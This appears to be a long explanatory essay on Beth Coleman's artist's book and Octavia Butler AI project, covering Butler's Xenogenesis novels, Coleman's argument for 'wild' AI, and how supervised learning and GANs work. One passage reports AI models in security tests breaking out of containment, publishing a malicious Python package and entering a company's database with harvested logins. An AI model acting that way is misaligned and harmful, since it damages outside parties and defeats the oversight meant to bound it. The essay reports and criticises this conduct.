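# Beth Coleman's "Reality Was Whatever Happened: Octavia Butler AI and Other Possible Worlds"

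## The book and the novels behind it

*Reality Was Whatever Happened: Octavia Butler AI and Other Possible Worlds* is an artist's book by Beth Coleman, an artist and scholar of technology at the University of Toronto. K. Verlag in Berlin published it in October 2023. It combines images that Coleman made with artificial intelligence (AI) and texts by Coleman and four other writers. Its theme comes from Xenogenesis, a trilogy of science fiction novels by the American writer Octavia E. Butler (1947–2006). In the novels, aliens rescue the survivors of a nuclear war and require them to have children who are part human and part alien. Coleman uses the story to imagine AI as a strange intelligence that people might live with. The book is part of a project she calls Octavia Butler AI, or OBAI, which also includes an exhibition of almost the same name.

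### The book and the exhibition

The book is a 132-page softcover, 14 by 21 centimetres, with a thread-sewn open spine, a foil stamp and a poster that wraps around the cover. The images are printed in full colour with silver as an extra ink. Wolfgang Hückel and Katharina Tauer designed the book with the publisher, which priced it at €27. K. Verlag's shop lists the publication date as 1 October 2023.

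The volume's introduction, "Processing Process", is a conversation between Coleman and Etienne Turpin, a philosopher and K. Verlag's general editor. The publisher offers it free online. The other contributors are JJJJJerome Ellis, an artist and musician who works on blackness, disabled speech and time; V. Mitch McEwen, who runs a design practice in Harlem and works between computation, architecture and black studies; M. Murphy, a Red River Métis scholar who holds a Canada Research Chair in science and technology studies and environmental data justice at Toronto; and Lee Smolin, a physicist who works on quantum gravity and a founding member of the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics. K. Verlag says these texts cover black computing, indigenous AI, "relational temporalities" and the "hummmm of digital repetition", but does not specify which writer covers which subject.

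The exhibition ran from 2 to 4 November 2023 at the University of Toronto's Centre for Culture and Technology, under the slightly shorter title "Reality was Whatever Happened: Butler AI and other Possible Worlds". The Varsity (2023), the university's student newspaper, reported that Coleman opened the show and released the book at the same event on 2 November. The University of Toronto Faculty of Information (2023) also announced a three-hour symposium for the following afternoon. The project had support from the university's Jackman Humanities Institute, the Canada Council for the Arts, and Google's programme for artists who work with machine intelligence. The exhibition was due to travel abroad from 2024, starting in Berlin, according to *Octavia Butler, aliens and more* (2023), an article from the Black Research Network, a Toronto research group that Coleman had directed.

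### Beth Coleman

Coleman was a DJ as well as an academic. In the 1990s she founded SoundLab in New York with Howard Goldkrand and Paul D. Miller, who performs as DJ Spooky. According to e-flux's *SoundLab*, the three began with weekly events at House of Ouch in Chinatown, gathered a collective of ambient musicians, and held parties at secret venues, including Andy Warhol's Factory. The media scholar Henry Jenkins met Coleman at a conference on race in digital spaces at the start of the 2000s. In *It's 2012. Do You Know Where Your Avatar Is?*, Jenkins (2012) recalled that she spoke on a plenary panel there and also performed as DJ Singe.

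Coleman took her doctorate at New York University in 2004 and taught comparative media studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 2005 to 2011. The title of her 2009 essay, "Race as Technology", already joins the two subjects of the later project. Her first book, *Hello Avatar* (2011), is about the figures that stand in for people online. She counts Twitter personas and Facebook pages as avatars, along with characters in virtual worlds, and compares them with the *persona* of ancient Rome, the public face on which a citizen's reputation rested. She uses the term "X-reality" for the resulting condition, in which daily life runs somewhere between the virtual and the real and online exchanges have effects in the physical world. She conceded to Jenkins that Second Life, a virtual world about which both had once been hopeful, was too hard to use to become popular. She thought the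 larger change had happened in ordinary messaging and social media.

That was an optimistic account of technology. Coleman told Jenkins that people had taken hold of online networks "to build the world we would like to see". Nine years later, however, her essay *Technology of the Surround* (Coleman, 2021), which holds much of the theory behind OBAI, describes a person who no longer communicates with a machine but has become "the object of machine-to-machine decision making". The user described in *Hello Avatar* has now lost control of the exchange, and the OBAI project starts from that loss.

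Coleman moved from the University of Waterloo to the University of Toronto, where she was an associate professor of Data and Cities when the book came out. University of Toronto Mississauga's *Beth Coleman* now gives her rank as professor. She was the founding director of the university's Black Research Network, and KMDI's *Beth Coleman* lists her as director of the university's Knowledge Media Design Institute. A fellowship at the Jackman Humanities Institute gave her time for a project called "Thinking the Limits: AI Unbound". According to the Jackman Humanities Institute's *Beth Coleman*, the project's premise is that every call for "fair" or "unbiased" AI places a limit on the technology, and that scholars might ask what AI could generate instead of only how to correct it.

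Coleman has close ties to Google. According to the speaker's biography in *Octavia Butler AI*, a University of Michigan notice for a talk on the project, she received a Google award for artists working with machine intelligence in 2021 and was a senior visiting researcher at the company in 2022. The visiting post was with Google Brain, then one of the company's main AI research groups, and with its Responsible AI team. Coleman therefore had support from one of the firms whose technology she criticises. The 2021 essay names Google as the contractor on a US Defense Department pilot project for processing data in drone warfare, her example of an AI application that one might simply refuse.

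### How a model learns from data

Coleman's criticism of AI depends on how engineers train a model. An AI model is a program with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. To train one to tell a house from a car, engineers supply examples rather than write a rule, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the model's answers fit the examples.

Coleman takes the details from a 2015 *Nature* article by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, three of the founders of the current approach. Their example is a program that sorts pictures into houses, cars, people and pets. The engineers first collect a large set of pictures and label each one correctly. They then show the model a picture, and it produces four scores, one for each category. If the picture shows a dog, the desired scores are 0, 0, 0 and 1, but an untrained model might give 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1,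 which makes "person" its best guess. A formula called the objective function measures the distance between the two sets of scores as a single number, the error. The training procedure then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller, and repeats the process with more pictures. A large system may have hundreds of millions of weights and as many labelled examples. Engineers call this supervised learning because the examples come with the right answers.

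When the error is small enough, the model is ready for unlabeled pictures, which engineers call data "in the wild". (Coleman uses "wild" in a quite different sense in her own argument.) A good model can then tell a Samoyed, a large fluffy white dog, from a white wolf by tiny differences between the animals, regardless of lighting, pose and background. Coleman grants that this is intricate work, but argues that the model works without any concept of what dogs are or where wolves live. It computes a score and outputs "dog" if the score is above a certain threshold.

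A model that learns only from examples will also learn any imbalance in them. The Varsity illustrates this with a set of 100 pictures of the Earth, 80 of which show it as square and 20 as round. A program that learns from this set to make new pictures will mostly draw square Earths. It is working correctly, since it has learned what the pictures had in common. The share of square Earths depends on how the program uses what it has learned. It would be about 80% if the program copied the proportions of its data exactly, and 100% if it always gave the most likely answer.

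Coleman mentions a well-known collection of face photographs, gathered from the internet, in which former President George W. Bush appears far too often because news photographs of him were plentiful and free. The typical face in such collections was a white North American man's. She also cites 2018 work by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru as evidence that machine vision can fail to detect Black people at all. Nobody has to intend this bias, and Coleman calls everyday AI bias "a passive state of reproducing the status quo". The same mechanism operates when a company uses a model to decide who gets a loan or a job interview. If loan officers once turned down sound applicants from a certain district, a model trained on those decisions learns to refuse other applicants from that district.

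Coleman accepts that sorting can be useful. A model that quickly and accurately finds pneumonia in a lung X-ray is useful because it puts each picture into one category or the other. Problems arise when the categories carry a history of exclusion. Coleman doubts that better data would solve these problems, which leads to her case for a "wild" AI.

### The Xenogenesis novels

Butler published the trilogy as *Dawn* (1987), *Adulthood Rites* (1988) and *Imago* (1989), and it has circulated since 2000 as *Lilith's Brood*. In the university's publicity for the exhibition, the Black Research Network, the Faculty of Information and University of Toronto Mississauga's *Beth Coleman Creates Octavia Butler AI* (2023) all misdate it as Butler's "1980 Xenogenesis trilogy". The difference matters a little because the books belong to the last decade of the Cold War. Butler later said she began them in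 despair during Ronald Reagan's first term as president, when she heard talk of "winnable" nuclear wars and wondered what would happen if he meant it.

*Dawn* (Butler, 1987) opens with Lilith Iyapo, a twenty-six-year-old Black woman, waking in a sealed room. Her husband and small son died in a car accident before a war killed nearly everyone else. She has woken here several times before, but at first she knows almost nothing about her situation. Voices from the ceiling question her but will not answer her questions, and after one long sleep she found an unexplained scar across her abdomen. Her captors once put a frightened little boy in with her. She taught him English and learned his songs, but when she next woke, he was gone.

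Lilith's captors are the Oankali, a species that travels between worlds. They have kept her asleep for most of the 250 years since the war, on a ship orbiting Earth beyond the Moon, while they made the planet habitable again. Jdahya, the first one she meets, tells her that his people argued over whether to save humanity at all. They had thought the war was a collective decision to die, and they usually don't interfere with such decisions. When Lilith asks what the Oankali want in return for their help, he says it is no more than humans can give, though more than she can yet understand.

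In return, the Oankali require humans to reproduce with them. They live by what they call trade, merging their genes with those of the species they meet so that both sides change. They have three sexes, male, female and ooloi, and the ooloi can read and rearrange genetic material inside their own bodies. The Oankali want human genes partly because humans are prone to cancer, which they regard as a talent for growth that they can use. They also believe they are curing a defect. They think humans are both highly intelligent and hierarchical, always driven to get above one another, and that the two traits together will sooner or later destroy the species. They call this the human Contradiction and cite the war as proof. Butler said in an interview that she had herself wondered whether there was "something really genetically wrong with us", so the diagnosis is more than an alien prejudice. It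 also serves the Oankali's interests, because they conclude from it that humans cannot be left to themselves.

Lilith's task is to wake other survivors and prepare them for life on the restored Earth. Many of them see her as a traitor, and one group kills her partner, Joseph. Without asking her, an ooloi named Nikanj, to whom she has become bound, then uses Joseph's stored genetic material to make her pregnant with the first child of both species.

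In *Adulthood Rites* some humans live with the Oankali and raise hybrid children, whom the novels call constructs. Others, the resisters, keep to their own villages. They cannot have children because the ooloi have made every human infertile, and desperate resisters steal constructs who look human enough to pass. One of the stolen children is Lilith's son Akin. Living among the resisters convinces him that humans need a branch of their own that stays outside the trade, as the Oankali themselves have. He persuades the Oankali to restore the fertility of humans who agree to settle on Mars, though they remain certain that the colony will eventually destroy itself. *Imago* follows another of Lilith's children, Jodahs, the first construct to become an ooloi. Jodahs heals the disease and deformities of a hidden village of humans, who then join the Oankali more willingly than anyone before them.

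Readers can see this as a rescue or a conquest, and Butler supports both readings. Without the Oankali, no humans would be left, yet for most of the story the resisters can have only hybrid children or none. In *After the end, the beginning*, a student reviewer in The Seattle Collegian concludes from the trilogy that "care without consent is not liberation". K. Verlag instead emphasizes a human fear of depending on other species to survive. That fear is in the novels, but it only partly describes Lilith's position. When she first meets Jdahya, before the lights come up, she is frightened of the unknown and of the cage she is in.

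### The source of the title

Coleman's title comes from the first page of *Dawn*. Lilith has just woken and notices that the room seems dim, then corrects herself and thinks that it is dim. She does this because, during an earlier spell awake, she had concluded that "reality was whatever happened, whatever she perceived". She knows that she may be insane, drugged, ill or injured, but she reasons that none of this can matter as long as she is locked up alone and in ignorance.

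In context, the sentence is a prisoner's working rule. Lilith cannot check what she perceives against another person's word or a view from a window, so she stops trying and deals with what is in front of her. She is not claiming that her mind makes the world. Coleman's title keeps the first half of the thought but drops "whatever she perceived" and the context of the cell. Beside a subtitle about "other possible worlds", the remaining words sound more like a possibility than a constraint, suggesting that whatever happens can become real.

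Butler shows the limits of the rule within a few pages. Lilith makes out what seems to be a thin, long-haired man in the corner of her room. When the light rises, she sees that he has no nose and that his hair, which begins to move by itself, is a mass of sensory tentacles. The figure, Jdahya, tells her that other humans have made the same mistake and were angry when they found out. She had taken him for the nearest shape she knew, and she wonders how her eyes could have deceived her so badly.

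## Coleman's argument for a "wild" AI

In "Technology of the Surround", her 2021 essay for the journal *Catalyst*, Coleman begins by asking for more "wild" AI, meaning AI that generates new possibilities instead of reproducing existing patterns. She is responding to calls for transparency and accountability, which are often taken for an ethics of AI. She doubts that such corrections can reduce harmful bias and make opportunity more equal, as their advocates want.

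Coleman carried this argument into the Butler project almost unchanged. The abstract for her University of Michigan talk on OBAI repeats the essay's opening nearly word for word, under the same epigraph. The keywords are the same, with Butler's name added. The only new idea is that the "alien encounters" in Xenogenesis also prompt the inquiry. The essay is therefore a good guide to Coleman's thinking as she began the project, though not to what the other contributors wrote for the book.

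### Why corrections fall short

Critics often call a neural network a black box because engineers can see what goes in and what comes out, but cannot tell from the layers in between why a given input led to a given output. Many reformers want to make these systems transparent, but Coleman is not convinced that opacity is the problem. A lender could publish every weight in its model, for example, and help the public understand its refusals better, while the model went on refusing applicants from the same district. Coleman therefore turns from how a system works to the purpose people give it. She cites a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan for the point that there is no single path to fairness, and concludes that designers have to intend the outcome they want.

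Coleman doubts that better data would fix machine vision's failures with Black faces. She treats them as a symptom of a system designed to sort, because supervised learning succeeds when it repeats the distinctions in its labels. The program that separates white dogs from white wolves cannot learn that wolves are wild, because it classifies a wolf only as "not dog". When a company sorts people in the same way, the system "learns to replicate as the future the conditions of the past".

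Coleman also traces this kind of sorting to eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by selective breeding. She cites the statistician Ronald Fisher's 1936 paper on classification in the *Annals of Eugenics*. The history is real, but a method's origin does not determine how it is used later. Coleman herself writes that supervised and unsupervised learning can each do harm or good, depending on local conditions. Her argument is stronger when it concerns the records a model learns from, such as the loan officers' past refusals.

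### AlphaGo Zero and learning without labels

Coleman's alternative is unsupervised learning, in which a program receives data without labels and looks for structure in it. Given many chairs, it might group them by features that no person would have picked, and then generate variations. Coleman acknowledges that people still choose the data and usually judge the results, and she does not claim that the program starts from a blank slate. It matters to her that the program itself works out which things are alike.

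Coleman's main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that Google's AI company DeepMind presented in 2017. It plays Go, an ancient board game in which two players place black and white stones to surround territory. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), earlier versions trained partly by supervised learning, in which the program imitated 100,000 games by top amateurs. AlphaGo Zero received only the rules and played against itself, beginning with random moves.

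As Silver and Hassabis explained in *AlphaGo Zero* (2017), the program combines a neural network with a search procedure that looks ahead through possible moves. As the program plays, training adjusts the network to predict the moves and the eventual winner more accurately. The improved network strengthens the search, which produces better games for the network to learn from. The program generated 4.9 million games in three days, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*. It then beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, by 100 games to 0. After 40 days it also surpassed the version that had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player.

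AlphaGo Zero developed strategies outside the human tradition. Coleman cares more about these strategies than about the program's victories, because it reached its strength without simulating how people play. She also sees wildness in its random opening phase, when it acted without a predetermined conclusion.

### The surround, the alien and the event

Coleman then asks what kind of thing such a system is. She argues that Western philosophy has mostly treated technology as a prosthesis, an extension of the person who uses it. She wants to think of AI as a partner, and looks for ways to describe a technology that is neither a master nor a tool.

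The "surround" comes from *The Undercommons* (2013), by the Black studies theorists Stefano Harney and Fred Moten. They picture colonial power as a fort and the surround as everything outside it, where people live beyond the settlers' government and its division of the world into masters and slaves. Coleman's model inhabitant is the maroon, a person who escaped slavery into the swamps and forests of the Americas. The maroon leaves that division altogether instead of becoming a master.

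Coleman calls this Black tradition of making and escape black techné. It unsettles fixed categories, often by turning the instruments of power to other uses. In her earlier essay "Race as Technology," she similarly asked what would change if people understood race as a technology instead of a biological fact. The maroon escapes the colonial sublime, Coleman's term for the way rankings of human life come to look natural and so go unnoticed. A credit score, for example, can look like a fact about the applicant even if it rests on decades of unequal lending.

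For Coleman, AI is a "technology of the surround" in two senses. Sensors and programs literally surround people and exchange data without them, and the technology has no clear borders and is hard to govern. She hopes that this might also let AI escape the purposes of the powerful. She sees the danger in comparing AI with the maroons, who were fleeing slaveholders who treated human beings as machines. She grants that Black freedom "cannot be equated with mindless machines", but keeps the comparison because AI might also unsettle the distinction between subject and object. However, she gives no grounds for thinking that AlphaGo Zero has its own reasons to flee, as the maroons did.

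Coleman takes the idea of an alien intelligence from a 2019 essay by Luciana Parisi, a philosopher of technology. In this view, people design AI, but it may come to think differently from them and move beyond their control. In a separate text for e-flux, Parisi discusses another Butler novel, *Mind of My Mind* (1977). Its villain, Doro, has lived for four thousand years by taking over other people's bodies, and he breeds telepaths for his own ends. His daughter Mary links telepaths into a network that outgrows his plan, and she eventually kills him. Parisi compares Doro to technology companies and Mary's network to the unplanned patterns their systems pick up from noise. In Parisi's reading, Mary's power remains tied to Doro's, so she is not simply a liberator.

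The last borrowing is "intra-action", a term from the feminist theorist of science Karen Barad. It describes an encounter that gives the things involved their boundaries, unlike an ordinary interaction between things that are already separate. Barad draws on the physicist Niels Bohr, for whom light is a wave or a particle only in relation to the apparatus that measures it. Coleman extends the idea to social categories, which institutions treat as fixed before any encounter. The label "high risk", for instance, is produced when a person, a file and a scoring system meet, though a bank may treat it as a trait the person already had. This account of classification is persuasive, but the physics adds little to it, because the behaviour of light is not evidence about how institutions classify people.

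### Does prediction only repeat the past?

The technical half of the argument is less secure. Researchers normally class AlphaGo Zero as reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a reward for good results, and distinguish this from unsupervised learning. Coleman notes the term and acknowledges that the method needs a specific goal and a set of rules, but this weakens her example. People set winning as the goal before the program made its first random move, and training then steadily replaced the randomness she admires with moves that win. The network also improved by learning to predict, so her best case of generative AI depends on prediction.

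GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, poses the opposite difficulty. During training, the model assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a passage of text. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next word, which is about 2.3 for a probability of 10% and about 0.7 for 50%. Training reduces this error, as it does with labelled pictures. Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the answers, so Coleman counts GPT-3 as unsupervised. Yet it learned by predicting what people had already written. She acknowledges that such systems pick up racism and sexism from the internet "in record time", which is the same reproduction of the status quo that she blames on supervised learning.

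Coleman acknowledges that predictive and generative AI are "not always divergent pathways to an output" and that wild AI is no panacea. She has since changed her target. According to KMDI's *Stream CTM 2025*, she and two other artist-researchers gave a talk criticising standardised solutions in generative AI that favour a "middle ground" and mirror a statistical norm. This criticism holds up better because it concerns what the systems produce and does not depend on how engineers trained them.

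Recent mathematics also counts against a sharp division. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on a standard method's approximation is as hard as solving some of the hardest known problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published messages in which she described a "completely new bizarre code" at the centre of the argument and called it "alien craziness" (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). She also complained that the paper was almost unreadable without AI help, and suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

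Six weeks later the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof took 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Aaronson (2026) mocked the phrase "stochastic parrots" in his title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The phrase dates from 2021, the year of Coleman's essay, and belittles language models as mere repeaters of text.

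Engineers first train systems of this kind to predict text, and these systems have now found proofs that no existing text contained. Coleman's view that prediction can only return the past is therefore too strong. But the proofs do not refute everything she says about learning. Developers usually follow text prediction with reinforcement learning, and Aaronson doesn't say how much each stage contributed. Mathematics, like Go, also has a strict test of success. A proof checker accepts or rejects each step, so a program can try strange ideas and keep those that pass. No comparable test exists for deciding who deserves a loan or what a picture of "a lawyer" should look like.

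### Different data or a different purpose

Coleman's proposal seems to conflict with her own claim about bias. She says that more diverse training sets will not fix it, yet she suggests that GPT-3 "might speak a different language" if it read Frantz Fanon, the anti-colonial writer and psychiatrist from Martinique, and the rest of anti-colonial literature, which would mean changing its training data.

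One could reply that Coleman means to change the system's purpose. A lender that balances its data adds files from a neglected district but still ranks applicants as before, whereas someone who trains a model on Fanon chooses the texts for their point of view, in order to make a different kind of system. This fits her remark that repairs amount to little until people recalibrate a system "toward a different end". Part of the difficulty remains, because the model would still learn by predicting the next word and would now reproduce a different body of writing. Somebody would also have to select the books, which would put the model under closer human direction than training on the open internet does. The result might be fairer than GPT-3 but no wilder.

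A recent audit of image generators shows why purpose matters. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell. The researchers wrote 150 prompts, such as "a person from Baltimore", with 50 each for occupations, places and surnames. Each generator made 100 images per prompt, or 15,000 images. Another AI model then sorted the people in the images into racial categories, and the researchers compared the proportions with US census data.

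They measured the gap by adding up the differences between the two sets of proportions and halving the total, so a perfect match scores 0 and a complete mismatch scores 1. If the census share for a prompt were 60% white and 40% Black, and a generator produced 90% and 10%, the differences would be 0.3 and 0.3, giving a distance of 0.3. Flux averaged 0.310, Imagen 0.312 and Stable Diffusion 0.452. All three showed too few people whom the classifier labelled Black. Imagen made only 172 such images and fell short of the census for every prompt where the Black share was above 5%.

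Stable Diffusion did worst by this measure, yet it produced the widest range of skin tones and the darkest on average. A designer who wanted to match the census would choose a different generator from a designer who wanted varied skin tones. Mucher and colleagues decline to make demographic accuracy the goal. They ask whether a model should reflect the fact that about 5% of American lawyers are Black or depict a more equal profession. Any school that buys one of these products therefore faces Coleman's question about ends as a practical choice.

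The audit does not test her claim about training data, because the researchers compared finished products and did not retrain them. The racial labels are also uncertain, since the classifier agreed with two human raters fairly well overall but poorly on who looked Hispanic. Still, the images gave some support to her suspicion of simple fixes. In all three generators, the people labelled Black looked more like one another than people in the other groups did, and merely generating more of them would not fix this. Asking for diversity in the prompt is unreliable too. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five generators. Some produced a better mix, some overcorrected and became uniform in a new way, and others hardly changed.

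### Wild outputs and wild actions

Coleman defines a technology of the surround partly by its "ungovernability", but she judges this quality in two incompatible ways. Early in the essay she treats it as a problem, because machines make decisions about people who cannot take part, and tangled contracts and permissions leave ethics "local at best". Later she sees hope in it, as AI moves further outside a system of command and control. She does not explain how people who already suffer from automated decisions would benefit if nobody could control the machines.

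Coleman's word "wild" could cover both an AI that solves major mathematical problems and AI agents that break out of containment, though the two call for very different responses. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalled that twenty years earlier, computer scientists would have taken either as a sign of danger, and he observed that both had now happened.

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had set each model to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine and told it that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for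 Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model kept reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real.

Anthropic attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. It found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the exercise. Anthropic was judging its own products, and it has engaged the evaluator METR to investigate independently. If its judgement is right, the models escaped their boundaries without becoming wild in Coleman's sense. The maroon is a poor guide to such a case, because the models would still have been pursuing the goal they were given, so firmly that they ignored the people in the way.

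Coleman never distinguishes wildness in what a system generates from wildness in what it does. People can inspect a strange image, Go move or proof and discard it before anything depends on it, but they have no such chance when a program acts on other people's computers. Her most concrete description of wild AI is of the first, safer kind. The system keeps producing versions "until its humans decide which path to follow", much as an artist chooses among generated pictures. Her language about escaping command and control goes much further than this.

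However, Coleman writes near the end that "the need to audit persists", and she insists that developers must still produce "datasheets for datasets", which document where training data came from and what it is fit for. She thinks the conditions for trust and experiment are missing and may never exist. But a datasheet describes what goes into a model, and the Claude incidents arose from what the models did with an open connection. Anthropic's tests before release had not indicated anything so severe. The company had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its permitted bounds.

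## From Butler's aliens to machine-made images

Coleman practiced the safer kind of wildness in the OBAI images, where a person chooses among a program's strange pictures. She told the Black Research Network that wondering whether AI could be a different type of intelligence from our own led her to ask, "what would it mean to engage with aliens in a meaningful way?"

### The speculative method

Judging by her accounts of the project, Coleman starts with a fictional encounter in which neither side understands the other, puts AI in the aliens' place, and asks what a meaningful meeting would require. She then builds an image system around that question and selects from its output. The University of Toronto Mississauga called this a "speculative lens" and said that the system should make people reconsider race, cognition and computability.

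The fiction lets the inquiry start before anyone has assigned the AI a task. An engineer who asks how to make a lending model fairer has already accepted that the model should rank applicants. Someone who imagines meeting an alien must ask what each side wants and whether either can refuse.

Like Coleman, Antonia Majaca and Luciana Parisi bring Xenogenesis into a discussion of computing. Their e-flux essay, *The Incomputable and Instrumental Possibility*, opens with Lilith waking in her cell. It describes the Oankali as nomads who search the universe for genetic information "to expand their intelligence", which makes them sound like a system that improves by taking in data.

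But the Oankali in Butler's novels are not simply stand-ins for AI. The literary scholar Smaran Dayal (2021), in *Octavia Butler and the Settler Colonial Speculative*, warns against reading science fiction by simple substitution and asks readers to take its invented world on its own terms first. Butler made the same complaint when critics read her story "Bloodchild" as an allegory of slavery, replying that she was writing about slavery only where she said so. Coleman's method can therefore yield good questions about AI, but events in a novel are not evidence of how AI will behave.

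### How Coleman made the images

Coleman began by gathering Afrofuturist pictures from the internet. Afrofuturism is art and writing that imagines Black futures, often through science fiction, and Butler is one of its best-known authors. According to the Black Research Network, Coleman then used generative modelling, unsupervised learning and curated data sets. The Varsity specifies a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network makes images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Coleman fed it the pictures and gradually used it to vary race and gender in the results.

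The project produced three series. *Alice* consists of portraits that merge a Black feminine figure with non-human ones, in the soft lines of an oil painting. Coleman later followed the digital images with actual oil paintings. The university's invitation to the exhibition showed two works from 2023, *Alice Supreme* and *Alice Supreme Doppelganger*. The *Oceanic* series uses the same model as *Alice*, with sea creatures and vivid colours.

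The *BPP* series takes its name from the Black Panther Party, the African American revolutionary party founded in 1966. Coleman made a model that produced landscapes infused with historical figures, and organised the images in groups. The Black Research Network says that all three series draw on Xenogenesis, especially on Lilith and the Oankali. The connection is easier to see in *Alice*, where human and alien meet in one body, than in *BPP*, whose figures come from American history.

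These public accounts omit the GAN version, the number of pictures in the data sets, the length of the training and the number of images Coleman rejected. They also differ slightly on the technique. The Varsity says OBAI uses a GAN, while the Black Research Network says only that GAN imaging "inspired" *Alice*. The *BPP* model may have been of another kind. Coleman described OBAI to the Black Research Network as an experiment in using these technologies for discovery, but nobody could repeat it from these accounts.

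### What a GAN learns

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the technique and compared its two networks to counterfeiters and police. The generator turns random numbers, called noise, into a picture. The judge, or discriminator, receives both real pictures from the training set and generated ones. It scores each picture from 0 to 1, estimating the probability that the picture is real. Training adjusts the judge to make fewer mistakes, then adjusts the generator so that the judge makes more, and repeats these steps many times.

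The contest has a formula:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here *x* is a real picture, *z* is noise, *G(z)* is the picture the generator makes from that noise, and *D* is the judge's score. 𝔼 means an average over many pictures. *V* is high when the judge gives high scores to real pictures and low scores to generated ones, so training adjusts the judge to raise *V* and the generator to lower it.

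If the judge gives every real picture 0.9 and every generated picture 0.1, *V* is log 0.9 + log 0.9, or about −0.21 with natural logarithms. When the generator improves until the judge can only guess, every picture gets 0.5, and *V* falls to log 0.5 + log 0.5, which is −log 4, or about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that no generator can push the value lower against the best possible judge, and that a generator reaches this minimum only if its pictures have exactly the same distribution as the training data, meaning that each kind of picture appears as often as it does in that data.

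The earlier example of 80 square Earths and 20 round ones shows why. A generator might draw both kinds flawlessly but in equal numbers. The best judge scores each kind by dividing its share of the real pictures by the sum of its shares in the real and generated pictures. A square Earth gets 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62, and a round one gets 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29. The value is about −1.28, so the judge still has a small advantage. Square Earths pass more easily, so training pushes the generator to draw more of them until they make up 80% of its Earths.

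Coleman wants AI to do more than reproduce existing patterns, but an ideal GAN reproduces them exactly. The claim in her exhibition's notice that her techniques "escape the regime of classification" also goes too far, because a GAN's discriminator is itself a classifier. Unlike the systems she criticises, it does not sort people by race or gender. Still, somebody had to decide which pictures counted as Afrofuturist before training began.

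A GAN can match the distribution of its training images without copying them. Goodfellow and colleagues printed the closest training example beside some of their generated images to show that the network had not memorised its data. A GAN can draw a round Earth that nobody has drawn before, but its training works against making round Earths more common than they are in the training data.

The proof also assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a training procedure that can change the generator's distribution directly, whereas engineers can only adjust weights. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) acknowledged that the results do not apply to deep networks in practice, and a survey, *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), makes the same point. A real GAN therefore departs from its data to some degree, which can easily make its pictures less varied.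 In what Goodfellow and colleagues called "the Helvetica scenario", the generator turns many different noise inputs into the same image because that image fools the judge.

### Where the novelty comes from

If training pulls the generator's output towards its data, most of what is new in OBAI must come from Coleman's decisions before and after training. The most important was probably her choice of pictures. When the artist Minne Atairu began making Afrofuturist images with AI, she found that the data set was biased towards white women, according to the NYU Center for Black Visual Culture's *How Can Synthetic Images Render Blackness?* By starting from Afrofuturist pictures, Coleman changed what counted as normal for the model. Her suggestion that GPT-3 should read Fanon takes the same approach and has the same limit.

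By 2023, Coleman seemed more willing to see this kind of change as an improvement. She told Teen Vogue, in an interview quoted in the Black Research Network's *BRN Director Beth Coleman shares thoughts on inclusivity and AI* (2023), that the training of most models lacked diversity, and she recommended including a more diverse group of people "in the room in the beginning". This position is closer to that of the reformers she had doubted in 2021 than her call for wild AI would suggest.

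Blending is a more interesting source of novelty because the program contributes something. Goodfellow and colleagues moved in small steps from the noise behind one handwritten digit to the noise behind another, and the generated image changed gradually from a 1 into a 5. Because a generator's output changes smoothly with its input, it produces intermediate images between one kind of picture and another. A generator trained only on women and sea creatures could therefore produce figures that belonged to neither group. Coleman has not said in these accounts whether she merged the figures in *Alice* this way, but the technique suits what the series shows.

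Such figures may be rare, which makes selection important. If one generated picture in a thousand is strange, an artist who makes 10,000 pictures will have about ten to exhibit. Visitors then see a wall of strange images from a model that mostly produces ordinary ones. In *Deep Else*, a critical survey of AI art, Grba (2022) argues that decision, assessment and selection remain human and socially embedded, however complex the tools become. Grba also thinks that talk of creative machines takes credit from artists and relieves them of responsibility for their choices.

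This weakens the comparison with AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games and could test each strategy by whether it won. Coleman's GAN learned from pictures that people had made, and it tested new pictures only by whether they resembled those. Coleman herself judged which ones were worth keeping. "Discovery" is still a fair word if it means that an artist finds something she had not imagined, as a photographer may on a contact sheet, but it would be misleading if it meant that the system had moved beyond the existing patterns on its own.

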